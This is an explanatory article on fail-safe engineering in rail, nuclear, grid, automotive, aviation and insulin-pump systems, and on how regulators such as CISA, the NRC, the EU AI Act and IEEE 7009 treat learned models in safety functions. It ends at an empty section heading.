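# Fail-safe design for AI in energy, transport and healthcare systems

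## What fail-safe means, and what a learned model changes

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless condition when part of it fails. Railways have relied on the idea since the nineteenth century, and power stations, aircraft, cars and medical devices all use some version of it today. Before anyone may depend on such equipment, regulators check what it must do, how it can break, and what happens when it does. These checks are harder to apply to learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Engineers have begun to use these models in systems that can hurt people.

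### A brake that needs air to stay off

The air brake on a freight train is a simple example of fail-safe design. A pipe runs the length of the train, and compressors on the locomotives keep the air in it at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi). Each car carries reservoirs of compressed air. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) explains that the driver applies the brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A valve on each car senses the drop in pressure and feeds stored air into a brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Raising the pressure in the pipe releases the brakes.

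If a hose between two cars comes apart, the pipe empties, the loss of pressure travels along the train at more than 900 feet per second, and the valves apply the brakes as hard as they can. No person or computer has to detect the fault, because the loss of pressure it causes is also the command to brake.

Locomotives also have a separate "independent" brake that works the opposite way. Air pressure applies it, so losing air releases it. This mattered in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, when a driver parked an oil train on a slope for the night with the automatic brake released, the independent brake on, and hand brakes set on the locomotives and two other vehicles. Firefighters then shut down the lead locomotive to put out a fire, which stopped the last working compressor. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, pressure in the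 pipe fell by about 1 psi a minute. When pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders had dropped to 27 psi, the train rolled away. It derailed in the middle of the town, killing 47 people.

The fail-safe automatic brake never came on. Investigators assembled a similar train, let it leak, and found that the pressure again fell too slowly to trigger the valves. So the label "fail-safe" always leaves out which failures the designer had in mind. A proposal at the standards body ASTM (2024) would extend a definition of "fail-safe" from normal and expected failures to all failures. The air brake easily meets the narrow definition, but Lac-Mégantic suggests that the wider one is much harder to meet, even for a device made of pipes and valves.

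### Safe states and the functions that reach them

A system's safe state is the condition it must reach when something goes wrong. In the American rules for positive train control, which stops trains before they collide or take a curve too fast, a safe state is one that "cannot cause death, injury" or damage when the system fails (Code of Federal Regulations, *Positive Train Control Systems*, 2016). Carmakers' main standard, ISO 26262, is less strict and requires an operating mode without unreasonable risk. Becker, Brewer and colleagues point out in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* that a system in this mode may be operating normally, operating in a reduced way or switched off.

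A safety function is an action that brings the system to a safe state within a set time, or keeps it there. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) repeats the formal definition, which ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event". For example, "close the fuel valve within one second if the flame goes out" would qualify, but "keep the furnace safe" is too vague.

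Some systems are dangerous if they stop, so they have to be fail-operational, which means that they keep working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance. Becker and colleagues use steering to show the difference. Some steer-by-wire cars, in which electronics carry the driver's commands to the wheels, keep a steering column as a backup. This design is fail-safe because the column takes over if the electronics fail. Without the column, a controller failure would leave the car with no steering, so the electronics must keep working after any first fault.

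The same part can also be fail-safe in one setting and not in another, depending on who or what is there to cope when it fails. Power steering that drops back to manual is fail-safe as long as a driver has both hands on the wheel. In a car that drives itself while the occupant reads, an immediate return to manual control no longer works, as Becker and colleagues note.

### The price of stopping quickly

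A spurious trip is a safety response to a hazard that does not exist. Suppose a machine becomes dangerous at 100 °C and its sensor can read a few degrees too high or too low. If the engineer sets the shutdown at 99 °C, the machine will sometimes overheat while the sensor reads 97 °C. Lowering the limit to 92 °C catches nearly all of those cases, but it also causes spurious trips when the real temperature is a harmless 90 °C and the sensor reads high. With the same sensor, the engineer cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

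Adding hardware changes this trade-off. A shutdown channel might miss a real hazard 1 time in 100 and have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in any given year. If a second, independent channel can also stop the machine, both miss the hazard only 1 time in 10,000, but the yearly chance of a needless stop rises to 9.75%. With three channels and a majority vote, the system misses about 3 hazards in 10,000 and stops needlessly in about 0.7% of years. Becker and colleagues describe the same choice for steering controllers. A pair can only detect that its members disagree, so it has to go to the safe state, while a set of three can outvote a faulty member and keep running.

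This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. The American rail rule *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236* warns specifically about common mode failure, in which components meant to back each other up all fail in the same way. Two models trained on the same data may well do this.

Needless stops are a safety problem as well as a commercial one. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, observes that unwanted downtime gives the people who run the machines a reason to tamper with the safety equipment. A bypassed guard protects nobody, so past some point a more cautious setting makes the plant more dangerous.

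### What a certifier traditionally asks for

Regulators mostly rely on international standards rather than inventing their own tests. They treat these standards as "accepted good practice", a phrase from the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2022). IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and many industries have their own related standards. The details vary, but a certifier reading an application will usually look for five things.

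The application should start from a complete specification of what the system must do in every situation it may meet. It should then trace each requirement to the part of the design that carries it out and to the test that checks it. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* describes carmakers following roughly this order. They define the safety requirements, then design an architecture with monitoring, diagnostics and fail-safe strategies to meet them. For the furnace above, an assessor could trace the sentence about the flame to the few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a limit, and then to the test record.

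The certifier also wants the system to behave predictably, so that test results will hold in the field, and wants a list of the ways it can fail. Under the rail rules in Appendix C, the product must detect any credible single failure that could create a hazard, and must reach a known safe state before it wrongly activates any physical equipment. The rules also cover what happens when a second failure combines with an undetected one. Where software controls a passenger train's power and fuel shutdown, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the railroad to have either software that cuts power and fuel when it fails or a way for the crew to cut them without electronics.

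The last item is change control. The evidence applies to one version of the system, so anyone who changes that version has to show which parts of the evidence are still valid.

On top of these requests sits a number. IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The IEC sets separate targets for functions that act rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, and for those that work continuously or that the plant calls on often. The continuous targets are rates of dangerous failure:

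| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Aviation has an even stricter target of below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures, which are normally those that would destroy the aircraft and kill the people in it.

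Rates like these make most sense for hardware, which wears out more or less at random. Software does not wear out, and its faults are what the standards call systematic failures. These have a definite cause, and only a change to the design or to how people make and run the system will remove them. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety began with random hardware faults and shifted towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions. Engineers know a great deal about avoiding such faults in ordinary software, but most of that knowledge relies on a written specification of what the program should do.

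### What training produces

Nobody has written down the rules a learned model follows, at least not in the usual sense. The most common kind, a neural network, is a long chain of multiplications and additions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect examples, such as camera images with labels that mark the pedestrians. A training program adjusts the parameters step by step to make the average error over the examples as small as it can.

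That average is a problem for safety because safety functions exist largely to handle rare events. If one training image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at night, a model can get every such image wrong and still score 99.99% overall. ISO/IEC state more generally that gaps in training data produce incorrect models, and that continuing to reinforce a model with common cases steers it away from rare but real events.

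The first item on the certifier's list, a complete specification, is therefore hard to provide even before anyone examines the model itself. Developers train a model to recognize pedestrians in an image because they cannot write a rule that does so. Not every learned model has this problem. Where science already explains how the inputs and outputs relate, ISO/IEC expect a model to be transparent and complete enough to satisfy the existing safety requirements. The hard cases are those where no such theory exists, which are also where people most want a learned model.

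A second difficulty is that a learned model can be wrong while every component works. When an air brake hose parts, the loss of pressure applies the brakes. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow still returns its answer on time and in the right format, so there is no fault to trigger a fail-safe response. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper on a planned standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, lists both worn components and a system's inadequate model of its environment as sources of failure. Most traditional fail-safe methods deal with worn components.

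### Opaque, changing and easy to mislead

Critics of learned models in safety systems often call them "unpredictable". The word covers three different properties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Engineers can print out every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. They cannot trace a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians" to a group of parameters in the way they can trace a temperature limit to a line of code. It is also harder to list the failure modes, which engineers normally do by reading the design and asking how each part could go wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for developers, in which systems that reason with explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify, while learned ones usually cope better with large problems. The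 workshop of researchers and practitioners behind the paper concluded that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved.

Some models also change after approval. In continual learning, the model updates its parameters with new data while it is in service. This makes changes harder to control, and ISO/IEC warn that it undermines verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from the behaviour that people tested. Even a transparent model can have this problem, such as a simple controller that retunes two well-understood settings every night. Developers can avoid it by freezing the parameters before approval, so that the model stays exactly as the certifier saw it. A frozen model can still become less accurate if its inputs change, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner and the new images look slightly different. Engineers call this drift.

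Adversarial inputs are inputs that somebody has deliberately chosen or altered to make the model err. They can change the output far more than random noise of the same size. Take a model that multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight *w* and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount *ε*, up or down, whichever raises the total, the output rises by *ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the output by only about *ε*√(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²). With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, roughly the number of pixels in a small grey image, the attacker moves the output 100 times as far as random noise typically does. Real networks are not plain sums, but they respond to small changes enough like one for the comparison to hold. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail on a change that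 a person would not see.

This makes the request for predictable behaviour harder to meet and the failure rate less informative. Ten dangerous failures in a billion hours is a sensible description of a relay, but the figure means much less once somebody is looking for the input that causes the failure and can present it at will. Transparency doesn't prevent this, because anyone who can read the weights of the simple model above knows whether to raise or lower each input to cause a failure.

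Freezing a network stops it from changing but doesn't affect the other two properties. A frozen network can give the same output for the same input every time, and an engineer may reasonably call that deterministic. But this repeatability only lets the engineer predict outputs for inputs that somebody has already tried. There are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and no test programme can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Ordinary software also has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, but an engineer who reads "close the valve above 100 °C" knows what the program will do at 140 °C without trying it. A network offers no such guarantee for an image that lies between two tested ones unless somebody proves one separately.

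How much this matters depends on how the model is used. ISO/IEC grade the uses by level. At one end, the model is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At the other, designers have isolated it so that it cannot affect a safety function. The levels in between cover models that only run diagnostics, models that engineers use only during development, and models that only change how often the safety system has to act.

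Engineers and regulators have drawn four different conclusions: keep learned models out of safety functions; let a model act under a simple monitor that can overrule it; certify a frozen version based on how its makers built and tested it; or approve a range of later changes in advance and watch the model in service. They disagree mainly over whether anyone can measure failure rates as low as the targets require, whether a safety argument still holds against a deliberate attacker, and whether there is a safe fallback when the model is wrong.

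## How fail-safe responses are specified in energy, transport and healthcare

Engineers who specify a fail-safe response have to settle seven things. The gas furnace from the previous section, which must close its fuel valve within one second if the flame goes out, shows all of them:

1. The hazard: unburnt gas collects in the chamber and explodes.
2. The safe state: the fuel valve is shut.
3. The trigger and its margin: the flame detector's signal drops below a level that glowing brickwork alone could not produce.
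4. The deadline: one second, because the gas takes longer than that to build up to an explosive mixture.
5. The response to lost power, sensors or communication: a spring shuts the valve when the current holding it open stops, and the controller treats a broken detector wire as "no flame".
6. The integrity level: how rarely the function may fail.
7. The reset: a person finds out why the flame failed and blows air through the chamber before relighting it.

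Designers usually have to calculate the trigger and the integrity level. The trigger must allow for the sensor error described earlier and for any further change while the system responds. If the machine that becomes dangerous at 100 °C has a sensor that can be wrong by 4 °C, heats up by 2 °C per second and takes two seconds to stop, the trigger must be 100 − 4 − (2 × 2) = 92 °C. A faster shutdown would allow a higher trigger, and so fewer spurious trips.

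Engineers set the safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing how often the hazard would arise with how often they could tolerate the accident. If the flame fails once a year and the owner will accept one explosion in 2,000 years, the function may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act. It therefore needs SIL 3, which for functions that act rarely covers one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

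The choice of safe state depends on what stopping does to people, and here the industries differ a great deal.

### A reactor trip, and the heat that remains

The main hazard in a nuclear reactor is that the fuel produces more heat than the coolant can carry away, and melts. Control rods end the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. To trip the reactor, the protection system cuts the current, and the rods drop in within about three seconds. Rods in a boiling water reactor enter from below, so high-pressure water has to drive them in. Compressed air holds shut the valves that release this water. In both designs, as in the air brake, a loss of power or air has the same effect as a command to stop.

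Under American law, Criterion 23 of the *General Design Criteria*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies to water-cooled nuclear plants, requires a protection system to "fail into a safe state or into a state demonstrated to be acceptable". The criterion covers disconnection, loss of electricity or instrument air, and harsh conditions such as fire, steam and radiation. Designers may choose a state other than the safe one if they can show that it is acceptable.

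The neighbouring criteria require that the protection system start automatically, that no single failure disable it, and that operators be able to test its channels while the reactor runs. It must also be separate enough from the ordinary control system that the failure of any one control component leaves adequate protection intact. The requirements for resetting the system come from engineering standards that the NRC incorporates by reference, and which standard applies depends largely on when the plant was licensed. One of them, IEEE 603, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, after which only deliberate action by an operator can return the system to normal.

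A reactor still needs cooling after the control rods are inserted, because radioactive material in the fuel gives off about 6% of full power just after a trip and roughly 0.5% a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, that is about 180 MW at first and 15 MW the next day. The NRC therefore requires a system to remove this heat and two physically independent power lines from the grid, in addition to a supply on site. One of the lines has to be available within a few seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident. Cooling therefore has to be fail-operational, even though the rods are fail-safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly after the earthquake, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

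### Disconnecting some customers to keep the rest

Operators cannot make an electricity grid safe by switching it off, because a blackout is the accident they want to prevent. Generation and demand must match at all times. When a large power station disconnects, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe, falls. European rules require power stations to stay connected only down to 47.5 Hz. Below that, they may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

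Automatic load shedding cuts off some customers before that happens. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires operators in continental Europe to disconnect 5% of national demand at 49 Hz and a total of 45% by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Operators can comply by disconnecting 5% at 49 Hz and another 8% for each further drop of 0.2 Hz. Small steps matter because cutting off too much demand at once would push the frequency too high.

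*Demand disconnection and demand reconnection*, an article of the European Commission's 2016 code for connecting demand to the grid, allows 150 milliseconds to disconnect demand after the frequency crosses the setting. The Commission also instructs operators to avoid adding deliberate delay. To limit false trips, operators must be able to block the function when voltage is between 30% and 90% of normal, a range in which a nearby short circuit can distort the frequency reading. The disconnection relay draws its power from the network it measures. If that network loses power, the relay stops working, but there is no longer anything to disconnect. Installing automatic reconnection requires the transmission operator's permission.

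North American rules specify a result instead of a schedule. *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, requires planners to show in simulation that their scheme can handle a generation shortfall of up to 25% of demand, such as 7,500 MW of generation for 10,000 MW of demand. The frequency must stay within set curves for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz (the normal value is 60). Planners must repeat the assessment at least every five years and review any event that separates part of the grid and pushes its frequency below the first load-shedding trigger.

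All of these measures guard against low frequency, but Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because of high voltage. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, voltage in Spain rose until generators began to disconnect. Three groups totalling about 2,010 MW disconnected within 20 seconds. Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no net work but strongly affects voltage, so each disconnection raised the voltage further for the others. Frequency then fell to 48 Hz, as Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* recounts, and load shedding began to disconnect customers.

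Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers leaves power lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage further. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, also reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. The panel found many interacting causes, including differences in how generators regulated voltage and what ENTSO-E (2026) calls "uneven stabilisation capabilities".

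Two of the panel's findings bear on how to specify safe states and deadlines. A generator that disconnects at high voltage has reached its own safe state, but the grid fails if enough generators do it, so engineers have to choose safe states for the whole system as well as for each machine. Spain's operators manually switched shunt reactors, which are large coils that lower voltage. At 12:32, about a minute before the blackout, roughly 58% of the coils' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time.

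### Trains can stop, cars can usually stop, aircraft cannot

For most train hazards, such as a red signal or a sharp curve, the safe state is a stationary train. The European Train Control System (ETCS) compares a train's speed with the limit and intervenes in stages. At a limit of 100 km/h, its specification sets a warning at 104 km/h, ordinary braking at 105.5 km/h and emergency braking at 107.5 km/h. The early stages give the driver a chance to slow down and avoid a needless emergency stop.

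When approaching a stopping point, the train's computer also has to allow for error in the train's measured position. It measures distance from the last electronic marker on the track, and the permitted error is 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled since that marker. After a kilometre that is 55 metres, so the computer calculates as if the front of the train were 55 metres further on than measured.

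Each country's railway chooses a time limit for loss of the radio link and a response, which can be an emergency stop, ordinary braking or no immediate reaction. Even without an immediate reaction, the train has permission to travel only as far as a known point, and the computer will stop it there unless it receives a new permission. If the train passes that point and makes an emergency stop, the driver has to acknowledge the event before moving again.

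Reaching a safe state is harder for an automated car because other traffic is moving around it. The industry calls this state a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a place where the car endangers few people. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays available. It requires the system to ask the driver to take over when it reaches its operating limits or detects a fault. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, with hazard lights on and braking that should not exceed 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off without the driver, who has to restart the engine before using the system again.

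At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during those ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. It therefore has to steer for more than half a kilometre after the system determines that it should not be driving, so the parts that steer and brake must be fail-operational. Even a completed stop can do harm. Some driverless taxis have blocked roads or stopped where people needed help.

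When something fails on a train, cutting the power and applying the brakes is nearly always the right response. Switching off the flight controls of an aircraft in flight would be the worst response, because the aircraft isn't safe until it lands. Designers therefore specify which functions must survive each failure. On many aircraft with electronic flight controls, the computers drop to simpler control modes when sensors fail, and the pilots keep flying with less automatic protection. Over an ocean, the nearest runway may be hours away. US rules normally keep a twin-engined airliner within an hour of a suitable airport, at the speed it can fly on one engine, unless the operator has special approval to go further.

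### An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor

Some medical devices adjust a treatment using measurements from the patient's body. The Johner Institute's *Closed-loop systems* gives the example of an insulin pump controlled by a device with a glucose sensor. The user typically has type 1 diabetes and makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Every few minutes, the controller reads the sensor and sets how much insulin the pump delivers.

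IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), numbered IEC 60601-1-10, sets out how makers should develop such controllers, and its scope explicitly includes adaptive controllers and neural networks. Its introduction warns that classical software validation may not ensure acceptable risk under all clinical and physiological conditions. The standard covers alarms, the logging of variables, and disturbances, which for a person with diabetes would include meals and exercise. It governs the development process, so the maker still has to supply the numerical values. A specification for a lost sensor might run as follows.

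Too much insulin lowers glucose until the person becomes confused, has a seizure or dies, sometimes within hours. Too little lets glucose rise and acids build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis that can also kill. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, which wears off in a few hours, so a person whose pump stops will soon have almost none left.

That rules out the two simplest safe states, stopping and repeating the last command. A person might need 0.8 units of insulin an hour between meals, with each unit lowering glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A healthy level before breakfast is about 90 mg/dL. If the pump shuts off at bedtime, the person misses 6.4 units over eight hours, which could raise glucose by about 320 mg/dL. If the sensor instead fails just after the controller has raised the dose to 3 units an hour for a meal, repeating that command for four hours would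 deliver 8.8 units more than the background need. That could lower glucose by as much as 440 mg/dL, less whatever the meal adds.

A dose that the patient and clinician set in advance does much better. If it is 10% too high, the error over eight hours is 0.64 units, or about 32 mg/dL. So the safe state is the preset rate, with no automatic corrections. US rules for pumps that take commands from other devices (21 CFR 880.5730) require safe therapy to continue when communication fails, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate.

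The trigger has to tolerate ordinary radio dropouts. Sensors typically send a reading every five minutes, and two widely used systems, Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5, stop adjusting the dose after 20 minutes without readings. A shorter wait would switch automation on and off all night, and users who get too many alarms tend to turn it off altogether. But if glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it can drop from 110 to 70, the usual threshold for "low", before the trigger fires. The maker should therefore restrict what the controller may do during the wait. If the last readings were low, the pump may already have paused insulin, and switching straight to the preset rate would restart it while glucose may still be low. Omnipod 5 partly addresses this by using the lower of the preset rate and its own recent average rate.

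After the 20 minutes, the pump can make the change at its next dose, which comes within five minutes. Insulin under the skin takes roughly an hour to have its greatest effect, so this deadline can be thousands of times longer than a grid relay's.

Other losses need their own entries in the specification. If the controller runs on a phone and the phone's battery dies, the pump must have the preset rate stored in its own memory. If the pump loses power or its tube blocks, a preset rate can't help, so the specification has to rely on an alarm and a person with an insulin pen. The most difficult case is a sensor that keeps sending believable but wrong readings. Some sensors, for instance, can read low when the patient lies on them. A timer that checks for missing data won't detect this, so the maker needs other checks, such as limits on the total dose and requests for a finger-prick test.

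Medical devices do not normally receive a SIL. Makers follow a risk management standard, ISO 14971, and a software standard, IEC 62304, which sorts software into classes A to C by the harm its failure could cause. An insulin controller would normally be class C because its failure could cause death or serious injury. The class determines how thoroughly the maker documents and tests the software, but it does not set a maximum failure rate like those in the SIL table.

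Unlike the industrial systems, these pumps generally resume automatic dosing by themselves once good readings return. Requiring a person to approve the reset would keep a sleeping user on the cruder treatment for longer, with little benefit. However, only the user or a clinician should change the preset rate.

| System | Safe state | Trigger | Time allowed | If power or signals fail | Return to normal |
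|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Rods in, cooling running | A measurement passes its limit | About 3 seconds for rods to drop | Rods go in; cooling needs backup power | Deliberate action by an operator |
| Grid, continental Europe | Some customers off, the rest supplied | 49 Hz, then further steps to 48 Hz | 150 milliseconds | Relay dies with the circuit it serves | Transmission operator sets the conditions |
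| Train with ETCS | Stopped | 107.5 km/h where the limit is 100 (emergency brake) | Depends on braking distance | Brakes apply without power; radio response varies by country | Driver acknowledges |
| Lane-keeping car | Stopped, hazard lights on | Driver ignores a request to take over | At least 10 seconds, then gentle braking | Steering and brakes must last until the stop | Driver restarts the engine |
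| Airliner | Landed | Failure of an engine or system | Possibly hours of further flight | Backup power and simpler control modes | Crew or maintenance staff |
| Insulin pump | Preset dose | 20 minutes without readings | Next five-minute dose | Preset dose, or an alarm if the pump itself fails | Automatic when readings return |

Every response in the table relies on a trigger that can be written as a number or a plain condition. A learned model's mistakes often provide no such trigger, as described in the previous section.

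### What regulators ask for when AI is involved

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most detailed official advice for industrial plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers.

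Several of its recommendations correspond to parts of a fail-safe specification. For the trigger, CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, for example when the model's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard. For the safe state, the agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also state that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new failure states, and they want operators to add these to existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. For resets, they advise buyers to agree with vendors on when AI features can be switched on or off, and to keep control of the switching themselves.

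A waterworks that lets a model set its pump speeds could apply this by returning to a fixed schedule whenever the pressure differs from the model's prediction by more than 5% for three readings in a row. CISA leaves such figures to each sector, which has its own safe states and procedures. A runtime monitor that relies on these thresholds catches only errors that show up in something the plant measures.

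CISA also advises operators to "limit active control" by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. This is sensible for a model that adjusts pump speeds every few minutes, but it can't work for a function that must respond within 150 milliseconds. A person can be too slow even when the deadline is closer to a minute, as with the Spanish shunt reactors. For fast functions, people can approve the limits in advance, but the fallback has to be automatic. CISA also acknowledges that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to take over when it fails.

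The agencies are firmest about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants because they can produce plausible but false information. CISA says that other kinds of model, when used at the level of a whole site, usually predict maintenance needs or advise operators. But it notes that some modern controllers already run small trained models locally, including to help maintain a known safe state.

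IEEE 7009-2024, the finished version of the P7009 standard for fail-safe autonomous systems mentioned earlier, is broader. The engineering body IEEE (2024) authorized the project in June 2017 and published the standard in July 2024. IEEE describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms, intended for developers, users and regulators. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, working group chair Wallace calls it a "requirement-based framework". It is free to read.

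Wallace also released the list of literature the group has used for the standard and a planned extension. Of the 505 sources, 365 are systematic reviews and similar syntheses, 70 are individual empirical studies, and six are what Wallace classes as operational. Wallace warns readers not to assume that a listed source influenced the standard. A general standard for everything from drones to surgical robots can help a designer ask the right questions, but it cannot supply the equivalent of 49 Hz, which has to come from people who know the particular hazard.

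The European Union's AI Act will make some of these duties binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one optional way to achieve this. Makers of systems that keep learning in service must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks, including corrupted training data and adversarial inputs. Article 14, on human oversight, calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This is easy to provide for a conveyor belt, but the maker of an insulin controller would have to interpret "halt" as a switch to the preset dose.

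These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to safety components in electricity, gas and water supply and in road traffic management, and the later one applies to medical devices. Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for those industries.

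### When the response to an attack is itself a hazard

Security software on office networks often responds to a suspected attack by cutting the affected computer off from the network. If it isolates a laptop by mistake, the owner loses an hour of work, but in an industrial plant the same response can injure people. CISA's guidance lists autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems among the possible uses of AI.

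Suppose a controller runs a pump that adds 2 cubic metres of a chemical to a tank each minute, and receives the tank's level over the network from another device. Security software detects unusual traffic and isolates the controller from the network. The pump keeps running on its last command, the controller no longer receives the level, and the operators can neither see the pump's status nor stop it from the control room. If the tank has room for 10 more cubic metres when this happens, it overflows in five minutes. If the software had only raised an alarm, the level signal and the stop button would have kept working while somebody investigated.

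False alarms make the comparison worse. If the software checks the traffic once a minute and wrongly reports an attack in 1 of 100,000 checks, it will isolate the controller about five times a year. If real attacks come once in ten years, the plant has more than 50 needless isolations for each justified one. CISA recommends comparing a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way. An attacker who learns what the software reacts to could also trigger an isolation on purpose.

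An alarm alone also carries a risk, because it leaves a real intruder connected. In December 2015 attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Faster isolation might have kept the power on for some of them. Staff restored the supply largely by going to substations and operating the breakers by hand, which they could do because the breakers still had a manual mode.

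It is sensible to specify isolation like any other safety response, starting with the state it leaves the equipment in. If the tank has a float switch wired directly to the pump, the plant can isolate the controller and the pump will still stop when the tank is full. Without one, the software could first cut the link to the office network and the internet, leave the controller connected to its sensors, and ask a person before isolating it further. European law may not require this analysis, because the AI Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components. An AI tool that can disconnect a plant's controllers could therefore fall outside Article 15.

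## The case for keeping learned models out of safety functions

The most cautious of the four views is that learned models should be kept out of the systems that shut a plant down when something goes wrong. A model may forecast demand, advise the operators or adjust the process to improve its performance. But the final safeguard, such as the spring-loaded valve that cuts off a furnace's gas, should be simple enough for an engineer to analyse completely.

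### Who holds this view

Nuclear regulators come closest to stating the full case. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They want technology to be "as simple as possible", so that engineers can understand how it fails and few unknown failures remain. They suggest that managing AI's risks in many applications may mean pairing it with the simplest possible technology, which stops the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. They also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Confidence in the whole system may therefore have to come from an architecture with several independent layers of defence.

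The regulators do not call for a ban. They describe the paper as neither a requirement nor guidance, and they accept that engineers may eventually learn to verify AI for uses where failure has serious consequences. They would already accept AI where failure is tolerable. For example, if a machine takes over work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, the lower radiation dose to workers may far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box. The NRC also held a workshop, recorded in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, to prepare its staff for safety reviews of future AI applications.

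Europe's railway engineers are similarly cautious. In April 2026 the standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. In the draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the drafting committee raises two problems described earlier: nobody can trace a requirement to a part of a learned model, and gaps in the training data make it hard to show how much the tests cover.

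The committee considers standards for AI in rail too immature to justify looser rules. It points developers towards functions that are not safety-critical and towards support tools, such as those that help write documents or prioritise tests. However, the draft does not completely rule out machine learning in functions with a safety integrity level (SIL), since it discusses what a developer would have to do to use it there.

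Grid regulators do not appear to have published a comparable position on learned models in protection relays. The nearest official advice is CISA's guidance, described in the previous section. The load-shedding relays that European law requires already work without learned models, since each one compares a measured frequency with a fixed threshold.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

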